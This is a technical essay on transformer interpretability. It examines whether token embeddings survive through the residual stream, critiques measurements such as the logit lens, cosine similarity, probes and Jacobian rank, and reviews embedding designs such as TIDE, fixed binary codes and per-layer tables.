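In an untied model, each token t has an input vector e_t and an output vector u_t. Guha found that the two are largely orthogonal and concluded that the model moves its states from an input space to a separate output space. The cosine alone can't support that conclusion, because the dot product u_t·e_t is the direct path's logit for repeating token t, and a value near zero means only that the direct path neither promotes nor suppresses repetition. In the untied OLMo model, a rotation raises the average cosine between a token's two vectors from 0.012 to 0.440, above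 the chance level of 0.17. This suggests that the two matrices arrange the tokens in partly similar ways, but along different directions.

The two vectors also play different roles. The input vector is a state, while the output vector reads states through dot products. If a change of axes M turns e_t into M e_t, it turns u_t into M⁻ᵀu_t. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, therefore convert the output vectors into states before comparing them. They use the columns of the pseudoinverse

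W_U⁺ = (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹W_Uᵀ

Column t is the state whose logits come closest, in squared error, to 1 for token t and 0 for all others. These columns change under M the same way the embeddings do.

The conversion matters even in a tied model, because a matrix's transpose is not generally its inverse. In the tied toy model, the embedding of A is (1, 0), but the pseudoinverse column for A is (⅔, −⅓). The pseudoinverse column gives A, B and C logits of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓, so it favours A and treats B and C alike. The embedding gives them logits of 1, 0 and −1, so it also favours B over C.

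Gu and colleagues propose tying W_E and W_U so that W_E is the exact pseudoinverse of W_U throughout training. This gives each token one consistent meaning at input and output. The direct path becomes ZZᵀ, where Z is a shared matrix with orthonormal columns. This product is still symmetric, so it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", and the layers still have to supply the order.

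In an untied model, W_E is the natural reference for the starting state and the first layers' inputs, and W_U or its pseudoinverse is the natural reference for the last layers' states. Applying W_U to the starting state gives the direct path's prediction of the next token, not the identity of the current one. Neither matrix is a natural reference for the middle layers, and a poor match with both doesn't mean the state contains little information.

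In a tied model, a late state close to the embedding of "Paris" may have kept "Paris" from the input or may encode it as the prediction. To tell which, a researcher can choose positions where the current and predicted tokens differ, and measure the state's dot product with each token's embedding. The researcher can then replace the current token with another that leads to the same prediction. If the component along "Paris" remains, it belongs to the prediction, and if it disappears, it came from the input.

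## Measure how much of the input embedding later layers keep

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examined the largest GPT-2 with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate state. At h_0, the lens returned the input token. After one layer, it almost never did, and instead returned rough guesses about the next token or unrelated words such as "Garland". nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early states resembling the input and late states resembling the output. Layers only add to the residual stream, so one might expect a token's embedding to stay visible for several layers.

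The first layer appeared to discard the input. The main evidence was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. The divergence of the lens's output from the model's final prediction fell abruptly after the first layer and then declined smoothly.

Commenters objected that the KL divergence isn't a distance, and nostalgebraist added a correction. The divergence is huge whenever the second distribution gives almost no probability to something that is likely under the first. If the final prediction gives one token a probability of 1, and the lens at h_0 favors the input token so strongly that it gives the predicted token only 10⁻¹³, the divergence is about 30 nats. For a uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, it would be 10.8 nats. Spreading the probability evenly would therefore reduce the divergence by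 nearly two thirds without using any information about the final prediction.

The correction instead measured the divergence from the input, which amounts to measuring how probable each layer makes the input token. That divergence also jumped after the first layer, but by far less. The input token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a token chosen at random would rank around 25,000. The ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers, so the rank depends on context as well as on the token.

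One test text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and ended with "Other times, when people say plasma". The lens ranked the first "plasma" high at its own position through much of the network. At the position just before the second "plasma", where the model had to predict the word, "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in another passage didn't fit this explanation.

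Other models give the opposite result. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Conti and colleagues followed the word "ashamed" through the 12 layers of their BERT model. The word's own embedding was the nearest to its vector up to layer 9 and the second nearest at layer 10, then dropped out of the top five. This is only one word. BERT also benefits less from discarding its input than GPT-2 does, because it is trained to predict the token that belongs at the current position, while GPT-2 has to turn the vector at that position into a prediction of the next token.

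### Larger terms can hide an intact embedding

In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) ran the smallest GPT-2 on 512 random tokens. After the first layer, the average state was 10.92 times as long as at the start, and by the last layer it was 109.8 times as long. The cosine between the starting state and each later state was close to zero.

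The cosines would be this low even if the embedding were intact. If the first layer adds only a vector orthogonal to h_0 and makes the state 10.92 times as long, the cosine with h_0 is 1/10.92, or 0.09. If later layers also add only orthogonal vectors, the cosine at the last layer would be 0.009. That is less than the 0.036 typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions, so at that depth a cosine can't distinguish an intact embedding from a deleted one.

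If the layers in the toy model add (0, 10) to token A's embedding (1, 0), the state becomes (1, 10). Its cosine is 0.10 with A's embedding and 0.995 with B's embedding (0, 1), so a list of nearest tokens would show B, even though A's embedding is still there in full. After RMSNorm, the first coordinate is 0.14, compared with 1.41 at the start. A later unit can make up for this with a read vector ten times as long, provided nothing else varies along the first axis. If other writes move that coordinate up and down by 3 from one text to the next, a difference of 1 is very hard to detect, and the embedding is of little use to the layers that read it.

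A better measure than the cosine is the coefficient of the token's embedding e in the state,

c = (h · e) / (e · e)

In the example, c is 1. It falls to 0 if later writes remove the embedding and turns negative if they overshoot. The growth in length makes c noisy for single positions. In GPT-2's last layer, writes about 110 times as long as h_0 contribute roughly 4 (110 × 0.036) to c by chance. Averaging over 10,000 independent positions reduces this to 0.04. Averaging doesn't remove vectors that all states share, so the analyst should first subtract the mean state and the mean embedding. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with a randomly chosen token's embedding as a control.

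In GPT-2, e should be the column of W_E, not h_0, because h_0 also contains a position vector. Song and Zhong averaged the states at each position over many texts, then divided the strength of the strongest direction in these averages by that of the strongest direction in all the centred states. On web text, this ratio was at least 0.97 up to layer 8 and fell to 0.075 only at the last layer. A similarity between h_0 and a middle layer may therefore come mostly from position. In Llama 2, which uses rotary encodings, the ratio stayed near 0.15 after the first layer.

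States also lengthen with depth in larger models. In GPT-2 XL they grow by about 4.5 percent per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. Since every layer reads a normalised copy, doubling the length of everything else roughly halves the embedding's share of what the layer receives. A model can thus reduce the influence of old content without subtracting it. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine with the original embedding drops substantially by mid-depth. This is weak evidence that token identity is gone, because the paper gives no figures and adding larger vectors would produce such a drop by itself.

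Each of the usual measurements has a blind spot of this kind.

| Measurement | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the token's own embedding | Whether the state points towards the raw embedding | An intact embedding among larger terms |
| Rank of the input token in the logit lens | Whether the readout favours the input token | Identity stored in directions that W_U reads weakly |
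| Growth in length | How far other terms outweigh the embedding | Whether any layer removed it |
| Trained probe | Whether a linear map can recover the token | Nonlinear codes, and whether the model uses the information |
| Removal of the embedding direction | Whether a result depends on that one direction | Copies of the token's identity in other directions |

A high rank in the logit lens is also ambiguous, because the model may be predicting that the token will occur again.

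### The first layer can re-encode the token

Every measurement that uses the raw embedding assumes that the model keeps storing the token in its original form, but the first layer can already replace that form. Its MLP reads the current token's embedding and can write a different vector for each token. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the current token, and the MLP is effectively a second lookup table with V entries. In models where the MLP comes after attention, such as GPT-2, its output also depends on context, though a large part of it may still be specific to the token.

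The sum of the raw embedding and this write is called an effective embedding. An analyst can compute it in two ways. One is to skip attention and pass each column of W_E through the first MLP:

ê = e + MLP_1(N(e))

The other way is to run the model on ordinary text and average the state after the first layer over all occurrences of each token. This average includes the typical effect of attention but needs many occurrences, so it works best for common tokens. Either table is useful only if the token determines most of the state. To check this, one can split the variance of the states after the first layer into variance between the token averages and variance of the states around their own token's average. If most of the variance is around the averages, no single vector per token describes the states well.

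The tied toy model shows that re-encoding can make a comparison with raw embeddings completely misleading. The table shows the model's states after the single layer that restores the right predictions.

| Token | Raw embedding | State after the layer | Cosine of the two | Nearest raw embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −0.71 | B |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | C |
| C | (−1, −1) | (2, −1) | −0.32 | A |

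After one layer, the raw embedding nearest to each of the three states is that of the predicted token, not the input token. This measure misses information about the input that remains in the states. The three states differ from each other, so anyone who has the third column of the table can identify the input token without error.

nostalgebraist considered an explanation of this kind, in which "plasma" survives as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", and found it unconvincing for two reasons. Each layer would have to memorise the new code separately, and the early states often decode to nonsense instead of plausible guesses. The first objection seems weak, because each layer has its own reading matrices and has to learn some directions to read in any case. The second does count against the idea that the new code consists purely of next-token guesses. It doesn't rule out re-encoding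 in general, since an effective embedding need not mean anything when W_U reads it.

### Joining word pieces into words

Early layers also have to process words that the tokenizer has split. Llama 2's tokenizer turns "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which suggests a compass direction. The last piece is the first position where the model can work out the meaning from all four, because a position can't use tokens that come after it. Attention heads there can copy information from the earlier pieces, and MLP units can then respond to the combination. Earlier work found such units in early layers that respond to the last tokens of split words, compound words and famous names.

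In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next one and each of the three before it from a single hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not drop this way at "Star" or at other tokens. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of words split into several tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles.

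They call this erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. They used it to score sequences of tokens. A sequence scores higher when the probes' probability for the tokens inside it falls more between layers 1 and 9, and lower when the probability for tokens outside it also falls. In Llama-2-7b, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences from the Wikipedia articles, and 44.9 percent of these were split words or named entities. In Llama-3-8b, it picked out about 900, and only 5 percent were split words or named entities. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so it splits fewer words, and its list contained more phrases, such as "gold medalists". In both models, the method missed most of the split words and names in the articles.

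The drop in accuracy is well supported, since it appears in two models and on several kinds of text, but it is less certain that the token's identity is gone. Each probe applies the same linear map at all positions. If the last piece of a word stores its identity along different directions from other tokens, the probe will fail there even though the information is available. Feucht and colleagues found that imbalances in the probes' training data didn't seem to cause the effect, but they trained on only 428,000 tokens, about 13 per vocabulary entry for Llama 2 and 3 for Llama 3. A probe trained only on last pieces, with enough examples of each, would be a fairer test of whether the information has disappeared or moved to different directions.

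### Later components can delete what earlier ones wrote

Re-encoding and growth leave the original term in the sum, but a component can also cancel that term by writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) identifies attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. The paper shows that this removal misleads direct logit attribution, which multiplies each component's output by W_U and treats the result as that component's effect on the prediction.

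Suppose an early head writes a vector that raises the logit of "Paris" by 3, and a later head removes that vector before it reaches the output. Attribution still assigns +3 to the first head and −3 to the second, so they appear to have strong, opposing effects on the output. The direct path can mislead in the same way, because W_U W_E x remains a term in the logits even if a later layer cancels it completely.

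The coefficient c helps to find components that delete the embedding. Since h is a sum, c is also a sum. The embedding contributes 1, and each component's write contributes another term, as does the position vector in GPT-2. A head whose term is negative across many tokens may be deleting the embedding. Testing this requires changing the amount of embedding in the head's input and checking whether its write changes in proportion, because the negative term could have another cause. In a tied model, for example, a component that learns to suppress immediate repetition also writes against the current token's embedding, whether or not the embedding is still there.

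Oskin measured a fading of early writes, which is consistent with both deletion and dilution. Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between successive layers that changed with the strength of the write they opposed, which is clearer evidence of deletion.

### How much of the token reaches the last layer

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured persistence by comparing each layer's state with the final state. They ran six models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each and recorded the state at the last position after every layer. They tested whether each state was closer to its own passage's final state than to the final states of the other 1,023 passages. In all six models, the passage's own final state was closer than the average alternative from the first layer on, although many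 individual alternatives were closer still.

The first and last layers are therefore linked, and the input token is an obvious possible explanation. Two passages that both end in "of" start from the same embedding at that token. Mudarisov and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 2,000 passages per model, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens. They compared each passage with the 39 others that ended in the same token and with 39 that ended in different tokens. The figures below give the share of these other passages whose final states were closer in cosine to the passage's first-layer state than its own final state was. If the first-layer state carried no information about the final state, the share would be about 50 percent.

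| Model | Same final token | Different final token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 25.3% | 5.9% |

Most of the apparent link in Qwen comes from the final token. The state beats chance by 44 percentage points when the comparison passages end in other tokens, but by only about 14 when they end in the same token. Those 14 points must come from the earlier text, which attention has already begun to bring in.

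Passages that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, and their final states may resemble each other for that reason alone. The resemblance therefore does not show that the embedding itself survives to the last layer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing passages that end in the same token but lead to different predictions with passages that end in different tokens but lead to the same prediction.

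The study also removed the direction of the final token's embedding from both the early state and the passage's own final state. At the first layer, the passage's own final state was still closer in cosine to the early state than the average alternative was in all six models, with mean margins from 0.016 in Gemma-2B to 0.112 in Gemma-7B. The result for ordinary distance was less stable; in Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the passage's own final state was closer than average only from layer 13.

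Mudarisov and colleagues take the surviving cosine preference as support for a contribution from context, while noting that the token's identity may also lie in other directions. The toy model shows how serious that limitation can be. After the re-encoding layer, B's state (−1, 0) is orthogonal to B's embedding (0, 1), so removing the embedding direction removes nothing, and the state still identifies B. The comparison between passages with the same final token is the stronger control, because it holds the token fixed however the model encodes it. (Excluding passages from the same document changed little, but on average only about six of the 1,023 alternatives came from the same document.)

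### Distinct states are not always easy to read

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at their last tokens, so the last state determines the entire prompt. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence of fading and erasure.

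The proof treats the model as a function of its weights.

1. Fix two different prompts and take the squared distance between their last states. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. The building blocks (exponentials, smooth activation functions, normalisation with a small constant in the denominator) all have this property, and combining them preserves it.
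2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ at an earlier position, for example, one can set a head to attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token.
3. Random initialisation hits a set of volume zero with probability zero. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map, and it can't squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. The conclusion therefore still holds after any finite number of steps.

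Exceptions have to be specially constructed, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping them changes nothing. The training result covers full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway and 0.620 at the end. The state vectors also get longer with depth, so these growing distances don't necessarily mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

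They then recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the states at one layer. The method tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later position. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, and using gradients to choose candidates reduces the average time from 3,890 seconds to 28. The method needs the state at every position. The theorem implies that the state at the last position alone is enough in principle, but finding an efficient way to use it remains an open problem.

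The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so its guarantee is limited on a computer, which stores numbers at finite precision. The smallest GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and specifying one of that length takes about 16,000 bits. A state of 768 coordinates at 16 bits each holds only 12,288 bits, so some prompts must share a state, even if nobody ever finds two that do.

More importantly, being distinct is a very weak property. The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, so it isn't evidence about what a trained model has learned to keep. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is strictly true, but people who use probes usually want to know whether a later layer could get at the information with one matrix multiplication. The recovery method doesn't test this either, because it reruns the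 model for every candidate, which no layer can do. Erasure at the last piece of a word is therefore compatible with the theorem, because the states for different pieces remain distinct even when the linear probe that used to separate them stops working.

Even information that is easy to read may have no effect on the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured this effect with Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B shows how a small change at the start affects the final state. The product has an effective rank of 6.7, so they conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 with random weights to about 42 near the end of pre-training.

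"Survive" is too strong a word because this effective rank, like the participation ratio, drops when a few directions are much stronger than the rest, even if every direction still gets through. If one direction has a strength of 10 and the other 4,095 have a strength of 0.1, the effective rank is about 20. A few outlier coordinates in the final state can therefore lower it. The result does show that most small changes to the starting vector affect the final state far less than a few others do. Replacing one token with another is a much larger change than a Jacobian describes, so its effect has to be measured by running the model.

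## Test what the starting vectors force on later layers

Some consequences of the embedding matrix follow from algebra and hold however long a model trains. Others only make certain computations harder to learn. To find out how much harder, researchers have to train models with a different design for comparison.

### What the embeddings strictly limit

If two tokens have identical embeddings and token identity enters the model only through h_0, swapping one token for the other changes no state in any layer, so later layers cannot distinguish them. This is why the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues has to exclude such cases. Later layers can still distinguish tokens whose embeddings are close but not identical, because a layer can magnify a small difference.

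A linear reader takes the dot product of h_0 with a fixed vector r. Its values for the whole vocabulary form a list of V numbers, W_Eᵀr. Since r has only d coordinates, the possible lists form a subspace of at most d dimensions. In the largest GPT-2, this subspace has 1,600 of 50,257 dimensions, or about 3 percent. If we assigned each token a random number, the best linear reader would on average account for only about 3 percent of their variance.

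The three toy embeddings, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), sum to zero, so the values that any linear reader returns for them also sum to zero. A linear reader that returns 1 for both A and B must return −2 for C, and none can return 1 for A and 0 for the other two.

One nonlinear layer removes this restriction. Take three MLP units whose nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with 0, and leave out normalisation.

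| Read vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each unit responds to exactly one token, so a weighted sum of the three units can produce any list of values. The units can also write in any direction, so the layer can send each token to any state. A linear reader of the new states again has only d dimensions, but training the layer determines which properties those dimensions contain. The rank limit on h_0 therefore limits the first layer's linear readers but not the model as a whole.

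### The matching limit at the output

Each token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with a normalised final state of d coordinates. If we put the logits for many contexts side by side, the table has V rows and a rank of at most d. Taking the softmax and then the logarithm subtracts one constant per context, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of the next token form a table of rank above d + 1, the model can't match all of them exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

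Specifying a probability distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary takes 50,256 independent numbers, but the final state of the smallest GPT-2 supplies fewer than 768.

In an extreme example, d = 1 and three tokens have output values −1, 0 and 1. The middle token's logit is always 0, and one of the others is always at least as high, so the middle token can never be the sole top prediction and its probability can't exceed one third. In general, a token whose output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors can never have the sole highest logit. Such tokens are much rarer in hundreds of dimensions, at least when the vectors are placed randomly.

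Adding layers can remove the input limit but not the output limit, because only the softmax acts after W_U. We can't tell from the rank alone how much the output limit worsens predictions, because most contexts allow only a few likely continuations, and a table of modest rank may approximate those well.

### Rare and similar tokens in TIDE

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) argue that looking up the token only once causes two problems. The first is that rare tokens get too little training, because an untied input embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the batch. The researchers took token frequencies from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 120 million tokens, and scaled them up to a training run of 200 billion tokens. They estimate that a token occurring once in WikiText-103 would get about 1,660 updates, while the most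 common tokens would get 1.66 billion.

The larger figure counts occurrences, not updates. At the calculation's batch size of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the run has 12.2 million steps, and an embedding changes at most once per step. The ratio is therefore about 7,000 to 1, not a million to 1.

The comparison also assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained with Adam. With their Adam settings, one isolated gradient moves each coordinate by about six times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size. A common token's coordinates move by at most roughly one learning rate per step. Rare tokens do get much less training, but the ratio of gradients exaggerates the difference.

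Their second concern is similar tokens. They put pairs such as "their" and "there", or 1847 and 1851, into otherwise identical sentences and measured the distance between the two states at each layer. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the distance stayed near zero through most of the network and grew only in the last few layers. They call this contextual collapse and write that the model permanently loses any distinction the intermediate layers erase.

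The paper's own measurement is evidence against this. The text before the swapped token is the same in both sentences, so the difference in later layers can only come from the two embeddings, and it must have passed through the layers where the states looked almost identical. Because the states grow longer with depth, the distance between them relative to their length would be more informative.

They also derive a lower bound on the MLP's error. Suppose two states are a distance δ apart, and the MLP should turn them into outputs a distance C apart. The MLP's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance, so its outputs are at most Lδ apart. The errors on the two tokens must together make up the rest, and the larger error is at least half of it:

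larger error ≥ (C − Lδ) / 2

With δ = 0.1, L = 4 and C = 1, the outputs are at most 0.4 apart, so the MLP must miss at least one target by 0.3 or more. With L = 10, the bound falls to zero.

The bound is correct, but whether it matters depends on L and C, which Jaiswal and colleagues don't report for their model. Normalisation also weakens the bound. If a state's coordinates have a root mean square of 0.05, RMSNorm can increase a distance of 0.1 to 2 before the MLP acts. With L = 4, the bound then allows outputs 8 apart.

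### Whether the gains confirm the diagnosis

TIDE adds K extra embedding tables to the model. In each layer, a small router computes K + 1 weights from the current state, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the token's K extra vectors to the stream. The last weight belongs to a zero vector, so the router can effectively switch the tables off.

With eight extra tables, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 59.7 to 60.7 at 750 million parameters, from 61.4 to 63.0 at 1 billion, and from 67.2 to 68.3 at 3 billion. The gains were largest for rare tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss fell by 0.704 nats for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 nats for the most frequent tenth.

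The tables clearly help, but they could help for reasons other than those proposed. Eight tables of 128,256 tokens and 2,048 coordinates hold 2.1 billion parameters, twice as many as the model they were added to. Jaiswal and colleagues kept the training data and settings the same but didn't compare TIDE with a standard model with as many parameters.

They prove that K tables multiply a token's total gradient by K, but this is almost true by construction because the proof adds up the gradients of K separate vectors. Each vector is updated no more often than a single embedding would be. *Beyond N-gram* (2026), a study of similar tables, points out that parallel tables train on largely the same occurrences and receive similar gradients.

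The pattern across frequencies is also less direct evidence than it looks, because cross-entropy is normally recorded for the token being predicted, while a better input embedding for a token helps the model predict what comes after it. Feeding in token identity may still help a model predict a rare word that has already appeared in the text, since the model can copy it.

Jaiswal and colleagues also switched off the tables' contribution in one layer at a time. Without the first layer's contribution, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent on every dataset. Removing the second layer's contribution raised it by 8 to 13 percent, and removing any one of those in layers 4 to 12 (counting from 0) raised it by less than about 2 percent. TIDE may therefore mostly give the model a larger effective embedding at the start. But removing one contribution at a time can understate the value of the later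 ones, because the other layers still supply the token's identity.

The router's behaviour supports their account better. In the last layer, it gives the zero vector 53 percent of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89 percent for the most common ones, so the model uses the tables more for rare tokens. Testing whether every layer needs the token's identity would require training the same model with the same tables connected only to the first layer. If that model did equally well, repeated access would not explain the gains.

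### Models whose token vectors never learn

A more drastic test is to freeze the embedding matrix before training. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as a small image, compressed the pixels to 1,024 numbers, and used these as the token's vector. The comparison models had the same architecture and training data but learned their embeddings. At 0.5 billion parameters, the loss curves were nearly identical.

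Bochkov also reports that the fixed-embedding model scored 22.29 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 11.37 percent for the ordinary one. He suggests that learning spelling and meaning in the same vectors causes interference. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they don't support any conclusion about reasoning. The images also contain useful structure, since tokens with similar spellings get similar vectors.

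Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, removed that structure too. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so each could be numbered with 16 bits. Each token's vector was its number in binary, repeated 64 times to fill 1,024 coordinates, so all the starting vectors lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions. Averaged over three runs, the model with fixed codes reached a perplexity of 2.36, compared with 2.44 for the model with a learned table. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same design.

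The result changed with more training. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) trained models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and vectors of 2,048 coordinates on 100 billion tokens of text. The table gives percent accuracy on tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and PIQA), school science (ARC-Easy) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

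| Input vectors | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79 | 66.04 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| 16-bit codes | 52.40 | 61.53 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| 16-bit codes, one more layer | 52.85 | 63.47 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| 16-bit codes, rescaled | 53.34 | 64.39 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

All versions used the same tokenizer, data source, number of training steps and output matrix design. The learned table adds 101 million parameters. The version with one more layer makes up about two thirds of that difference but still does much worse than the learned table on three of the four tests, so the missing parameters alone don't seem to explain the gap. Each design had only one run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

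On LAMBADA, the learned table's lead over the plain codes grew from 3.3 points after 48 billion tokens to 5.0 after 100 billion. Short training may also explain the earlier tie, since the smaller models made only about 5,200 updates, compared with 381,470 for the larger ones. In OLMo-1B, the input embeddings still pointed mostly in their random starting directions after 20,000 steps, so the learned table in the smaller study had probably learned little.

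The rescaled codes show that the length of the starting vectors matters as well as their direction. An unscaled code with eight ones has a length of 32, which can outweigh what the early layers add to the stream. Bochkov rescaled every nonzero code to a length of 0.9, which learned vectors typically have at the start of training, and LAMBADA accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

A learned starting geometry is therefore useful but not necessary. The layers can build the missing structure from vectors that contain almost nothing except the token's identity, even when the input has 16 dimensions instead of 2,048. It is unclear which restriction causes the loss of 2 to 5 points, because the codes are fixed, binary and low-dimensional at the same time. In the smaller study, Bochkov lists the missing controls, including fixed random vectors and a learned 16-dimensional table.

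### Vectors built from spelling

In Shravan's Kronecker embeddings, part of the geometry is fixed and the rest is learned. A token's code has one coordinate for every combination of a byte and its position in the token, such as "r in first place". A learned matrix then maps this code to the width of the model. Before that mapping, "separate" and the misspelling "seperate" have a cosine of 0.88, but the cosine between "compute" and "commute" is nearly as high, at 0.86. The codes for "run" and "RUN" do not overlap at all.

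In a GPT-2 model with about 124 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the byte-based vectors lowered the validation loss from 3.378 to 3.295, averaged over three runs. Both models used the same layer architecture, data and training schedule, but the baseline tied its output matrix to the input embeddings, while the byte-based model had a separate output matrix and 3.1 million more trainable parameters overall. The gain could therefore come from untying the matrices rather than from the byte-based vectors. Training a third model with separate learned input and output matrices would distinguish between these explanations.

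The starting geometry did affect the model's predictions. Across 110 pairs of prompts, each with and without a typo, the byte-based model kept the same top prediction in 55.5 percent of pairs, compared with 47.3 percent for the baseline. The difference is only nine pairs, comes from one run of each model, and has the same confound.

Shravan also looked at nearest neighbours after the first two layers. The share from the same word family fell from 28 to 16 percent in the baseline but stayed at 22 to 23 percent in the byte-based model. Vector length may explain the difference, because the byte-based vectors probably start out much longer, and early layers have to write much more to rearrange the neighbours of long vectors. In a companion experiment, the byte-based vectors' coordinates had a standard deviation of about 1, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the learned table. Repeating the measurement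 with equal starting lengths would show whether layers also preserve a spelling-based geometry better.

### Token tables inside the layers

The strict limit on tokens with equal embeddings does not apply to Google DeepMind's small Gemma 4 models. These models also have per-layer embeddings, so two tokens that start with the same vector can still get different vectors from a later layer's table.

Several research designs use per-layer tables differently.

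- *JTok* (2026) multiplies each coordinate of the MLP's write by 1 plus a token-specific amount. The table changes the strength of what the MLP writes and adds nothing of its own.
- *STEM* (2026) changes the gated MLP common in current models, in which each unit multiplies two readings of the state. It replaces one of these readings with a number from the token table. By its account, Google's version instead adds a small extra block beside the ordinary MLP.
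- *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) uses the same replacement as STEM, and found it the most efficient way to add embedding information in its experiments.

Measuring what a model's tables contribute requires a matched model without them, so a released model alone isn't enough. *Beyond N-gram* trained such a pair on the same data with the same compute, though the model with tables has more parameters. It found that token frequency largely determines how well the extra tables train. Adding tables therefore doesn't solve the rare-token problem by itself, because a rare token's entries in every layer are still trained on the same few occurrences.

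It also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the input embedding, to see where adding token identity again would be useful. But cosine similarity can fall even if the embedding is still intact. Adding a table to one layer at a time and retraining would be a better test.

### Streams with more room

The remaining designs mostly keep the starting vectors as they are and enlarge the stream. In an ordinary transformer, enlarging the stream also enlarges every weight matrix, so researchers can't tell whether an improvement comes from the larger stream or the extra parameters. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the vector at each position with a matrix. A head reads a weighted sum of the matrix's rows and writes by adding multiples of its output to the rows, so adding rows requires only a few more weights.

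The experiment compared six models shaped like the smallest GPT-2, with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers per position. All six trained on the same data, and their parameter counts and compute differed by less than 1 percent. The loss fell with each increase in stream size. The model with the largest stream needed 25 percent fewer training tokens to reach the final loss of the model with 768 numbers. At 768 numbers, the matrix design only matched an ordinary transformer, with training losses of 3.42 and 3.43, so the gain comes from the stream's size, not its new format.

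The rank limits can't explain this gain, because they are the same at 768 and 4,096 numbers. The embedding still supplies 768 numbers per token, which weights shared by all tokens spread over the rows, and the unembedding still reads 768 numbers. The larger stream gives the layers more room for what they write, while the starting vectors stay in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions. This is good evidence for the idea of limited bandwidth, at least at this scale. (The design has a practical cost. In a larger comparison, it needed 58 percent fewer arithmetic operations to reach the transformer's loss but took 4 percent longer, because each step ran more slowly.)

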